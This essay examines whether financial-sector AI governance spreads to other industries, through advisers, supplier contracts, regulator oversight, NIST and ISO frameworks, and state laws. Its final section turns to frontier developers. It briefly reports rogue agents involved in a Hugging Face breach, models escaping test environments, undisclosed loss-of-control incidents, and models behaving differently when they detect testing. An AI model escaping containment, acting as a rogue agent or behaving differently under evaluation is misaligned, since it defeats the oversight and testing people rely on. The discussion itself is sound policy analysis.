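### Advisers with something to sell

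Consultants and law firms have an incentive to make voluntary texts sound compulsory. EY, for example, describes the COSO guidance as "requiring real-time evidence" of how AI shapes judgments, although COSO has no power to require anything. A finance director who reads only EY's summary could easily budget for a legal obligation that doesn't exist.

The same thing happens with the FS AI RMF, which some advisers, including Verapath, present as a coming benchmark for examinations. These advisers benefit even if the prediction is wrong, because clients still pay for the preparation. The prediction may also increase adoption, since firms that expect the framework to become a benchmark will adopt it and their suppliers will then hear about it, which is a reason to expect some spread within finance. For companies without examiners, the prediction rests only on the adviser's judgment, and there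 is little sign so far that they are adopting the framework.

The practices that advisers carry to other industries seem to depend on what they can sell there. KPMG's international organisation and several of its national firms have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates (KPMG International, 2025). KPMG Canada (2026) said that certification had given it "practical experience and insights we can share with clients". Professionals spread practices by sharing experience in this way, but the standard KPMG chose suits both its bank clients and its other clients. A consultant with clients in ten industries will usually find a general framework easier to sell than a bank's.

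### When courts accept the paperwork

Advisers' recommendations can acquire legal weight. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman traced how this happened in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers warned employers about lawsuits, often exaggerating the risk, and recommended visible structures such as written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. As these became common, judges began to treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law regulates end up shaping what it means.

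In two 1998 cases, for instance, the US Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some claims of harassment by a supervisor. Employers had to show that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct the harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies they offered. A policy with a complaints procedure became the usual evidence.

"Reasonable care" in deploying AI is just as vague, and advisers are now filling that gap with committees, inventories and certificates. If Edelman is right, a court may one day accept these as proof of care. But by the same argument, courts are more likely to accept practices that judges see everywhere, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework, than the FS AI RMF. Deference is also not automatic, as the FTC's response to LifeLock's card-security certificate showed.

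Formal structures can still change what people do, and the best evidence again comes from employment. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly used data on 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to test which diversity measures increased the share of women and Black people in management. Training and evaluations aimed at managers' bias did least. The largest gains followed when employers made someone responsible, through an affirmative-action plan, a committee or dedicated staff. Edelman accepted that symbolic structures can have real effects, partly because the people who run them may press for change from inside.

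ISO/IEC 42001 is more promising than a training course or a published set of principles because it requires a company to say who is responsible for its AI. But a company can comply by appointing a junior officer with no power to delay a release, which falls short of the "effective challenge" that SR 11-7 calls for. A customer or a judge would learn more from a record of the releases the officer stopped than from the ISO certificate.

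## Do purchasing terms spread them through suppliers?

A customer that wants more than an ISO certificate can put its demands in the contract. Banks do this more thoroughly than most buyers, because regulators hold them responsible for their suppliers' mistakes. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Capital One to refund about $140 million to two million credit card customers, because call centres the bank had hired had misled them into buying extra products.

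Suppose a bank buys a chatbot from a software company that also sells it to hospitals. If the company meets the bank's demands by improving the chatbot itself, the hospitals get the improvement too, without them or their regulators having to do anything. If the company instead signs a separate agreement with the bank, the hospitals don't benefit.

### What a bank asks for

The main US text is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued in June 2023. Its starting principle is that a bank has the same duty to operate safely and legally whether it does a job itself or pays a supplier to do it. The bank should therefore keep an inventory of its third-party relationships, check suppliers before signing and monitor them afterwards, with the most effort on critical activities.

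This guidance is no more binding than the agencies' guidance on models, but it covers every kind of supplier, including sellers of generative AI, which the model guidance leaves out.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and others since January 2025. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, any outside company that supplies them with cloud computing, software or data analytics counts as a technology supplier, so AI developers with bank customers do too. DORA lists terms that contracts with these suppliers must contain, and the list is longer when the service supports a critical or important function.

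| Subject | US guidance of 2023 | DORA, for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Periodic independent audits; the bank may accept existing reports | The bank, its appointee and its regulator may inspect the supplier and copy documents |
| Incidents | Prompt notice of security breaches, with their likely effects | Help at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand |
| Subcontractors | Notice of their use, and possibly a veto | The contract states whether the supplier may subcontract, and on what conditions |
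| Exit | Return of data, and no penalty if the bank's regulator orders it to leave | A transition period long enough for the bank to move |
| Regulators | The contract acknowledges that regulators may examine the work | The supplier must cooperate fully with them |

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets US regulators examine work that a supplier does for a bank as if the bank had done it on its own premises, so they don't depend entirely on the contract for access.

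AI makes some of these terms harder to write. PYMNTS's *Regulators Propose Audit-Ready Controls to Govern AI* contrasts ordinary software, which gives the same output for the same input, with AI systems, whose outputs can vary and get worse over time. A supplier of accounting software can meet its duty to give notice by announcing each new release. A bank can't tell from a chatbot supplier's announcement whether the chatbot now gives customers different answers about overdraft fees, so the bank also needs a right to test the chatbot.

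The FS AI RMF, the finance industry's voluntary framework, covers where a supplier's training data came from, what else the supplier does with the bank's data, and whether it discloses its own suppliers, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). Suppliers can use the framework too. ZwillGen expects the framework to influence contract negotiations, but tells clients to resist any argument that the companion lexicon sets a binding standard of care.

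*The New Gatekeepers* (2020), by the law professor Rory Van Loo, examines technology, banking, oil and pharmaceuticals and finds that US agencies have turned large companies like the bank into "enforcer-firms". Through rules, guidance and court orders, the agencies make these companies reserve the right to inspect their business partners, and pressure or punish partners that break the rules. This gives regulators with small budgets a large force of inspectors, though Van Loo warns that a badly designed version creates power that nobody holds to account. However, the bank's inspectors have reason to look only at work done for the bank, so they will ask how the supplier tests the bank's chatbot but not how it tests the hospital's.

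### One product or two?

The US agencies note in their guidance that suppliers may offer a standard contract and that a bank can ask for changes or an addendum. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google Cloud all offer financial customers supplementary terms on matters such as audits and regulators' access, and have added terms for DORA. A retailer that rents the same servers signs the ordinary contract, so the terms that banks obtained mostly don't extend to customers outside finance.

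Whether changes to the product itself spread to other customers depends a good deal on cost. In an invented example, a software company has 2,000 customers, 100 of them banks. The banks want a searchable record of every answer the chatbot gives, which costs $600,000 to build. They also want a yearly visit from their own auditors, which costs the company $20,000 per customer in staff time.

Once the company has built the record, offering it to the other 1,900 customers costs very little, and the company may be able to charge for it. Extending the audit visits to everyone would raise their cost from $2 million a year to $40 million. The company will probably include the record in the product and limit the visits to banks through a contract addendum. Controls that a supplier pays for once therefore have a fair chance of spreading beyond finance, unlike those that take staff time for each customer.

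Record-keeping tools from AI developers fit this pattern. In July 2024 OpenAI introduced tools that let companies send records of their employees' ChatGPT conversations to archiving and data-protection software. It named finance, health care, law and government as the intended industries, but offered the tools to every customer on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic added a similar feature to its enterprise plan in August 2025, so companies outside finance on either plan can now keep the records that a brokerage must keep.

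That is reasonable evidence that a control demanded by regulated customers reached unregulated ones. It is weaker evidence that finance was the cause, since hospitals and law firms also need records, and it does not show that the furniture maker has turned the feature on.

Exit terms reached other industries by a different route, through a law that covers every industry. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers, normally within a 30-day transition period. In early 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers to move their data out. AWS did so worldwide and linked the change to the Data Act. A retailer's right to leave therefore looks more like a bank's than it used to.

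Companies can also impose terms on suppliers without a regulator behind them. In *The New Wal-Mart Effect* (2007), the law professor Michael Vandenbergh found that more than half of the largest firms in eight retail and industrial sectors set environmental requirements for their suppliers. He argued that networks of private contracts were partly substituting for regulation where governments had not acted. He counted requirements, so the finding doesn't show how many factories became cleaner.

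Purchasing terms also spread more easily through factories than through software companies. If a factory installs a chimney filter to satisfy Walmart, the air is cleaner whoever buys the goods, and running the filter only for Walmart's orders would be awkward. A chatbot company can turn on logging, human approval or extra testing for one customer and leave them off for the next.

### Who has the upper hand?

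A bank's terms can spread through a supplier only if the supplier accepts them. UK financial firms increasingly depend on AI built by others. A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey found third-party AI in 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

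Many of these firms therefore rely on the contract instead of validating the model. The most common governance difficulty, chosen by 54% of respondents, was applying model risk management to suppliers' models. If a supplier won't explain how it built a model, a bank without its own independent test can rely only on the supplier's promise.

Suppliers are in a strong position because buyers have few alternatives. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank research which found that reliance on a small group of AI providers could expose financial firms to the same risks even when they use AI for different tasks. A mid-sized bank that insists on inspecting one of these providers may have to go without its model, while the provider keeps its other customers.

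Small banks also had this problem with older technology. In 2017 the FDIC's inspector general reviewed 48 technology contracts at 19 banks and found that many lacked detail on keeping the service running and responding to incidents. The US Treasury reported in 2023 that financial firms, especially smaller ones, had trouble negotiating with the large cloud companies. So even in finance, contracts did not fully pass regulators' expectations on to suppliers, though both findings are older than the current guidance.

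The 2023 guidance recognises that a bank may have limited negotiating power. It suggests that the bank decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, look for another supplier or do the work itself. A bank with enough engineers could realistically do the work itself by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, and that possibility gives it some leverage with suppliers.

The largest banks have more bargaining power. JPMorgan Chase budgeted about $18 billion for technology in 2025, and in April of that year its chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published an open letter asking its suppliers to put security ahead of new features and make products secure by default. Hospitals that buy the same products would benefit as much as banks, because the request concerns the products rather than JPMorgan's contracts. It is unclear how many suppliers changed anything as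 a result.

Use of AI is concentrated among buyers too. In the UK survey, the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of the systems reported. Ten such firms asking for the same terms could have more influence on suppliers than a thousand small firms with differing requests. The US guidance mentions that banks may gain an advantage by negotiating as a group.

#### Shared tools

The AI governance framework that banks and technology companies write together through FINOS, an open-source foundation, could make banks' questions to suppliers more uniform. It lists risks, such as a chatbot leaking confidential information to the company that hosts it or a model changing behaviour after an update, and controls for them. Anyone may read and reuse it. Fifty different questionnaires mostly create work for a supplier's sales staff, but a supplier that gets the same 20 questions from every bank can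 answer them once and may find it worthwhile to change its product.

Technology companies that take part gain influence, because they help write the controls that customers will later ask them to meet. Merrison, who works for a software company, urged FINOS members to use the US agencies' planned request for information to shape whatever replaces SR 11-7 for generative AI. The agencies' guidance could then include text that suppliers and banks wrote together.

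Most of the risks in the FINOS framework would be familiar to a hospital. But the framework also draws on general sources, including NIST's work, which a hospital can use directly. PYMNTS reported that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published due diligence guidance in 2026 that covers the whole AI supply chain in any industry. There is no good count of companies outside finance that use the framework.

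### Supervising the suppliers directly

Some suppliers serve so many banks that regulators now oversee them directly. Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities collected financial firms' records of their technology contracts, then assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system and how easily firms could replace it. In November 2025 they named 19 critical providers, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, SAP and Bloomberg (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025).

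The lead overseer can demand information, inspect a provider and issue recommendations. A provider may decline a recommendation if it explains why within 60 days. DORA's fines, up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, enforce the overseer's access to information, not its recommendations. The strongest sanction still works through the provider's customers. If a provider ignores a serious risk, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it.

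Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited. The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the European subsidiaries of AWS, Google and Microsoft, but the American parent companies of some other providers, such as Kyndryl.

The UK has its own list of critical third parties. The Treasury designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). UK regulators can make rules for these companies and enforce them.

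Neither list names a specialist AI developer. In January 2026 a UK parliamentary committee told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*). So far the Treasury has designated only the cloud providers. EU officials told a conference in Paris on 2 December that specialist developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, and Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic remain outside the oversight regime.

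Google blurs the distinction between cloud providers and model developers because it develops frontier models and sells them through its cloud business. But regulators oversee cloud providers for availability and security, not for whether a model's answers are accurate or its lending advice is fair.

This oversight is among the parts of financial regulation most likely to help other customers automatically. A cloud company runs a bank's systems and a retailer's in the same buildings, often on the same machines, so if an overseer persuades it to fix a weakness in its backup power, the retailer benefits too. Bradford would call the service non-divisible. But HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* limits UK oversight to systemic services for the financial sector, excluding the companies' wider operations. If OpenAI ran a dedicated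 service for banks, regulators could improve that service without changing the ChatGPT that everyone else uses.

### Governments as customers

Governments buy more than even large banks can, and their terms cover every kind of public work. If purchasing can set a general standard for AI, government contracts should be among the first places to look.

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies spend, told agencies to stop AI suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid contracts that would make it hard to change supplier. In December 2025 it added terms for large language models, under an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Suppliers must commit to principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and hand over documents such as their acceptable-use policy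 and a summary of the model's capabilities and limits. The large developers already publish most of these documents, so the document requirement changes little for them or their other customers.

The older Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has had more time to show an effect. Since 2011 it has given cloud services a single security assessment, based on NIST's controls, that any federal agency can reuse. AWS has responded in two ways. Its ordinary US data centres are authorised at FedRAMP's "moderate" level, so a retailer using them is on infrastructure that has passed a federal assessment. For the "high" level, AWS runs separate facilities called GovCloud, so the stricter version has stayed with the government and its contractors.

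AI developers have also built separate versions for government customers. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, and Anthropic announced Claude Gov models for national security customers that June. Anthropic said these models were less likely to refuse work with classified material, a change it probably would not want to make for all its customers.

States and cities have mostly copied federal terms or one another's, much as public bodies copied New York's cybersecurity rules. GovRAMP, a non-profit set up in 2021 as StateRAMP, adapted FedRAMP for state and local governments, and Texas has its own programme. California asks bidders to disclose generative AI in what they sell. A coalition of local governments that San José started in 2023 shares model contract terms and a standard AI factsheet for suppliers to fill in. US bank regulators suggested similar group negotiation to banks.

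It is harder to tell whether government terms reach private customers, and the best study of this is about buildings. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), by Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel, compares California cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard with similar cities that had no such policy. In the cities with a policy, private developers also adopted the standard more often, and more local professionals became accredited in it. One explanation is that builders and architects learned the standard for the city's projects and then offered it to other clients more cheaply.

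Something similar could happen with AI if engineers who learn to document a model for a federal agency do the same for a manufacturer. But the building standard already existed for private use, and the cities only increased demand for it. Their example therefore gives much more reason to expect purchasing terms to spread a general framework such as NIST's than a bank examiner's checklist. No comparable study of AI contracts seems to exist, and the federal terms are too recent for one.

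### When the buyer wants fewer limits

Banks generally use contracts to get more control over a supplier's AI. The Pentagon has used its buying power to remove a supplier's restrictions.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence contracts and can stop other contractors from using its products in their defence work.

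In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

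The designation works like flow-down, since the Pentagon is using its contractors to control which AI other companies buy. A defence contractor that drops Claude from its military work may find it simplest to drop it everywhere, for the same reason that a supplier with bank customers may prefer one product. The exclusion of a supplier would then spread, but the contractor's own testing of AI might not improve.

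The dispute doesn't appear to have changed the terms either side offers anyone else. OpenAI said its own agreement with the Pentagon kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That agreement governs only the Pentagon's use. Anthropic kept its restrictions for other customers. A bank that buys from either company still negotiates its own addendum, and it might reasonably ask to keep the supplier's restrictions on misuse and to get enough notice to find a replacement if the supplier cuts it off.

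## Does finance set the general AI standard or follow it?

A company with no bank or government customers can still take its AI rules from a published framework. People disagree about whether finance has influenced such frameworks more than they have influenced finance.

On one view, finance sets the general standard. Bank regulators published guidance on testing models twelve years before NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and large banks employ people solely to look for flaws in models that others built. General frameworks also leave most of the detail to the reader, and finance has already worked much of it out. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, produced the FS AI RMF, a finance version of NIST's framework. It gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for each of its 230 control objectives, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing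 the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). Anyone can download the example controls free. A hospital that already organises its AI work under NIST's headings could look up the same headings in the finance version and find example controls for each.

The other view is that general frameworks come first and finance adapts them. Banks and hospitals use chatbots built on models from the same few developers, so they face mostly the same risks. NIST published a generative AI supplement to its general AI framework in July 2024, while US bank regulators were still working from a 2011 document that is poorly suited to chatbots. A company outside finance has little reason to read a bank's adaptation when NIST's original is free and written for every industry.

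The people who write frameworks usually list their sources, so it is possible to check who borrowed from whom.

### What finance took from NIST

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: govern (setting policies and responsibilities), map (identifying what a system is for and whom it could harm), measure, and manage (acting on the results). Each function has categories and subcategories. KPMG, which contributed to the FS AI RMF, says the Cyber Risk Institute kept all three levels and placed its control objectives beneath them: 81 under govern, 47 under map, 59 under measure and 43 under manage.

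In places the institute also kept NIST's wording. NIST's *Govern*, part of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, includes the subcategory "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." The finance version repeats this sentence and adds an objective beneath it about incorporating laws, contracts and industry requirements into the firm's AI policies.

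The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes the FS AI RMF as an adaptation of NIST's framework. Its listed references also include SR 11-7, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions. The FS AI RMF therefore takes its structure from NIST, though bank guidance influenced its content.

Finance's representatives also draw on standards and practices from outside finance when they talk to regulators. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has consulted on sound practices for AI. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation* asked the board to cite the FS AI RMF alongside NIST's framework, and praised the draft glossary for matching NIST and ISO/IEC 42001. It also recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components and data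 sources. Software makers already keep similar lists.

### What NIST took from the banks

NIST also borrowed from finance. In its Playbook, at least ten of the govern function's 19 subcategories cite bank regulators' guidance on models: SR 11-7, the OCC's handbook for examiners, or an earlier version of Canada's E-23. The Playbook's material on the manage function also cites SR 11-7.

Some of NIST's advice is recognisably from banking. It recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, put a named person or team in charge of it, and record where each system's documentation and source code are. It describes such inventories as "a common element of traditional model risk management approaches". It also recommends managing development and testing separately, and having experts with the authority to change a design provide "effective challenge", the guiding principle of SR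 11-7.

The phrase "effective challenge" is better evidence of borrowing than the advice on separate testing. Engineers have their own tradition of independent verification, and the Playbook cites an engineering standard on the subject, so NIST could have arrived at that advice without drawing on banking. But "effective challenge" is a bank supervisors' term, and its presence in both texts is hard to explain unless one influenced the other.

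Some practices have moved from finance into general AI guidance and back. For example, bank examiners expected inventories of models in 2011, NIST recommended inventories of AI systems to everyone in 2023, and the Cyber Risk Institute brought NIST's subcategory on inventories back to banks in 2026.

But bank guidance is one source among many. The Playbook cites a federal accountability framework for AI far more often than SR 11-7. It also cites academic work on documenting data and advice on disability and hiring. NIST also softened what it borrowed. Large banks often use "three lines of defense", in which separate teams develop a system, manage its risk and audit it. NIST says this may be impractical for smaller organisations and suggests their leaders build a culture of challenge instead.

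NIST did not intend the AI RMF to replace industry rules. It calls the framework "non-sector-specific" and tells organisations to follow any existing risk guidelines in their industry. They should decide for themselves how much risk is reasonable only where no guidelines exist. Under that guidance, a bank would keep its regulators' criteria, and a furniture maker would set its own rather than copy the bank's.

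The US bank agencies have withdrawn two of the texts that NIST cites, SR 11-7 and the OCC handbook. The Playbook still recommends inventories and effective challenge, which it took from those texts. NIST is now revising the AI RMF and will update the Playbook afterwards. The revised text could drop the bank references but keep the ideas, or drop both.

ISO/IEC 42001 draws much less on banking, if it draws on it at all. The only other document it requires readers to consult is an ISO vocabulary of AI terms. An annex lists finance among the industries where the standard can apply, along with health, defence, transport, employment and energy. A bank examiner would recognise the standard's internal audits and management reviews, but these come from the outline of leadership, planning, operation, evaluation and improvement that ISO also uses in its standards for quality and information security.

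### How general AI laws treat banks

Legislators can influence whether general AI rules borrow from financial rules or the other way round. They decide what a regulated firm may do instead of following a general law, and which frameworks count in a company's favour.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of banks and insurers | Reward for following a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but high-risk duties do not yet apply | Existing governance rules satisfy some duties | Meeting official European standards creates a presumption of compliance |
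| Colorado SB 24-205 | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect | Banks exempt if examined under equivalent rules; insurers exempt if subject to state rules on algorithms | A defence for firms that follow NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No general exemption for banks; insurers deemed compliant in their insurance business | None |
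| Texas HB 149 | In force since January 2026 | Banks that obey banking law comply with the ban on discrimination; the ban does not cover insurance services regulated under insurance law | Protection linked to NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework |

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets banks meet only some of its duties by following existing banking rules. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system must have a quality management system, but it can meet most of that duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to it. It must still follow the Act's own requirements for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. A bank that uses somebody else's high-risk system can also meet its duty to monitor that system by following its existing governance rules. But the Act's requirements on data quality, human oversight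 and accuracy apply equally to high-risk systems in banking and recruitment.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) would have gone further. Banks and credit unions would have counted as compliant if a regulator examined them under published guidance or rules on high-risk AI that were at least as strict as the state's law. The guidance or rules would also have had to require regular audits for illegal discrimination and action to reduce it.

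Probably few banks could have met those conditions. SR 26-2 is not binding, so it hardly "requires" an audit, and a bank would have needed to point to some other text. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* calls the exemption "murky".

Colorado replaced the law before anyone could test this. The governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as lending, hiring, housing and insurance. Companies must tell people beforehand that they use such software and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. They must also offer a chance to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review.

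The reviewer must have training and the power to override the decision, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply default to the software's answer. This review resembles effective challenge, but applies to one person's application instead of a whole model. Banks will have to provide it because a general state law requires it, regardless of their examiners' views.

Lenders get a smaller concession. They already send rejected applicants a notice under federal credit law, and Cooley tells clients that this can also serve as the state's notice. Under the bill, though, the federal notice must also meet the state's requirements, and a standard letter listing the reasons for a rejection might not mention automated software. The bill suggests that a lender can fix this by adding a short statement that it used such software, with instructions for finding out more.

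Colorado's new law treats other industries more favorably than banks. It largely exempts health providers and insurers covered by federal health privacy law, except when they hire staff, and it accepts the procedures that schools already follow for student records. An exemption is therefore weak evidence that legislators admired an industry's AI controls.

Texas has a narrower concession for banks. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate illegally against a protected group. A federally insured bank counts as complying with that ban if it obeys all federal and state banking laws. The act's other bans, such as those on systems designed to encourage suicide or crime, contain no such provision.

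### Why an exemption contains and a safe harbour spreads

An exemption depends on who the firm is. Under Colorado's 2024 law, a retailer that copied a bank's entire model-risk programme would still not have qualified for the bank exemption, because no bank regulator examined the retailer. Exempt banks would have had less reason to learn the general rules, and the two groups would have shared fewer templates, advisers and controls.

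A safe harbour can protect any company covered by the law that follows a named framework, so all of these companies have a reason to read the framework. Advisers then tell companies about the protection. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, a law firm's guide to the Texas act, suggests that companies align their AI programmes with a recognised framework such as NIST's, and lists the safe harbour as a benefit. In the cost comparison for spreading financial rules, this protection is an outside benefit (*B*).

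The Texas safe harbour protects companies less than the term suggests. To escape liability through it, a company must substantially comply with NIST's supplement or another recognised framework, and must also discover the violation through its own internal review. The protection also matters less because the act mostly forbids deliberate misconduct, which few companies expect to commit.

Suppose the furniture maker has 100 AI systems, and real controls cost $2,000 a year for each, or $200,000 in total. The largest penalty in Texas for one violation that a company cannot cure is also $200,000. If the company thinks it has a 1% chance of one such violation a year, complete protection is worth at most $2,000 a year to it. It might adopt NIST's headings for that amount, but not the controls. Protection is worth more if one faulty system can cause hundreds of separate violations, or if the company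 expects a court in another case to treat its use of the framework as evidence of reasonable care.

A safe harbour can also disappear when the duties it goes with are repealed. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to run a formal risk management programme and assess the impact of each high-risk system, and it offered a defence for following the NIST and ISO frameworks. The 2026 law dropped all three, so companies in Colorado lost a reason to adopt either framework before they had used the defence.

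A safe harbour might instead spread a financial framework to other industries. Texas accepts any "nationally or internationally recognized" risk management framework for AI, and Colorado's 2024 law would have let the attorney general designate one. A bank could argue that the FS AI RMF qualifies, partly because it is closely related to NIST's framework. The furniture maker could argue the same, but it has no reason to take the risk when the act names a free alternative. Neither state's law names a bank regulator's text as a framework for firms outside finance.

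### What firms outside finance use

Surveys are a poor guide to whether all this has affected practice at firms outside finance. About a third of respondents to Stanford HAI's survey named the NIST AI RMF as an influence, but the published figures do not separate financial firms from the rest.

Even if financial firms are a small part of a survey's sample, they can make it unclear how many other firms use NIST. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 firms, 150 are financial and 330 report using NIST. If all the financial firms are among the 330, then 180 of the other 850 firms use NIST, or 21%. If none are, 330 of the 850 do, or 39%.

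No public survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask hospitals, retailers or manufacturers about the financial texts. Even within finance, there is no good public count of firms that use the FS AI RMF. More than 100 financial organisations helped develop it, according to KPMG, but that doesn't show how many have adopted its 230 control objectives. The Cyber Risk Institute's submission to the Financial Stability Board would have been a natural place for an adoption figure, but it doesn't include one.

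On this evidence, no AI framework is a de facto standard yet, because most firms do not voluntarily follow any single one. The NIST and ISO frameworks come closer than any financial-sector text. GDPR was the only text that a majority named in the Stanford survey, but it is a legal requirement and covers personal data in general, not AI specifically.

The evidence that bank guidance influenced NIST is unusually good, because the Playbook records where NIST found some of its ideas, but it covers only that step. A manufacturer that keeps an inventory of its AI systems may have taken the idea from the Playbook, from ISO/IEC 42001, or from the list of software its IT department already kept. No study appears to show that a company outside finance gave someone the power to stop a release because NIST had recommended effective challenge.

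## Would bank-style rules work for frontier AI developers?

A power to stop a release would matter most at the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Bank examiners have no authority over how these companies work. In autumn 2026 examiners were asking banks whether they could control autonomous AI systems. Anand and colleagues also mention that rogue agents developed by OpenAI had a part in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and better controls at a bank would have made no difference to that breach.

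Bank rules on AI apply to the deployer, the firm that uses a model in its own business, but much of the risk from frontier AI arises earlier, at the developer. A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, like any other file. A model can escape its test environment, or the developer's staff can give it too much access before anyone outside has seen it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told the Senate in September that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. These groups want strict federal law, but a commentary from the Cato Institute, which generally distrusts regulation, also calls the risk of losing control of such models real.

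A rule for developers could also reach much further than a bank rule, since a change to a model reaches everyone who uses it.

### The bank elements, applied to a developer

The easiest bank rule to apply to AI developers would be the inventory, a list of the models a bank uses. A developer would list every model it has trained, including experimental versions and ones that only its staff use, and record where copies of the weights are and which agents can reach which systems. Training produces many intermediate versions, so somebody would have to decide when one counts as a new model. But a developer needs most of this information anyway to protect its weights.

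Risk tiers are harder to transfer because banks assign them by use. The OCC's framework for examiners begins with a "clearly defined and documented" purpose. A general-purpose model has no such purpose when training ends. The same model may draft a wedding speech, rewrite a hospital's billing software or look for weaknesses in a bank's network. Frontier developers therefore tend to sort models by what they can do. For example, they test whether a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once the model passes a threshold.

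A developer could apply capability thresholds to the model itself and the OCC's tiers to each of its own uses of the model, because those uses, unlike the model, have a specific purpose. An agent that writes training code and can start large computing jobs would rank high on the OCC's criteria, because it has a lot of authority and people cannot read everything it writes.

Independent validation changes the most, because a frontier model makes no forecast like a bank's prediction of 300 defaults, which validators can compare with the 460 that occurred. Testers instead mainly look for bad behaviour and try to work out what it means if they find none. If an agent completes *n* independent tests without a serious failure, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. (At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5%.) After 3,000 tests without a serious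 failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. If customers then give the agent 10 million tasks a day, a rate consistent with the tests could mean 10,000 serious failures a day. Reducing that upper limit to one a day would take 30 million tests without a serious failure.

Using tests to predict how a frontier model will behave assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested. Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check, because nobody can wait for enough disasters to happen. Validation can therefore find dangers in a frontier model, but it can't certify safety in the way that a back-test certifies a credit score.

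SR 11-7's "effective challenge" would also need validators who understand the model and can delay its release. Few people outside the developers have the skills for this. Thomas (2026) estimates in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor it better than most banks can monitor their own models. It can see misuse as it happens and change or withdraw the model the same day. It loses that ability when it lets people download the weights, and loses some of it when customers, including banks, insist that it keep no record of their conversations. The developer has to monitor agents that work inside the company itself, because no customer will report problems with them.

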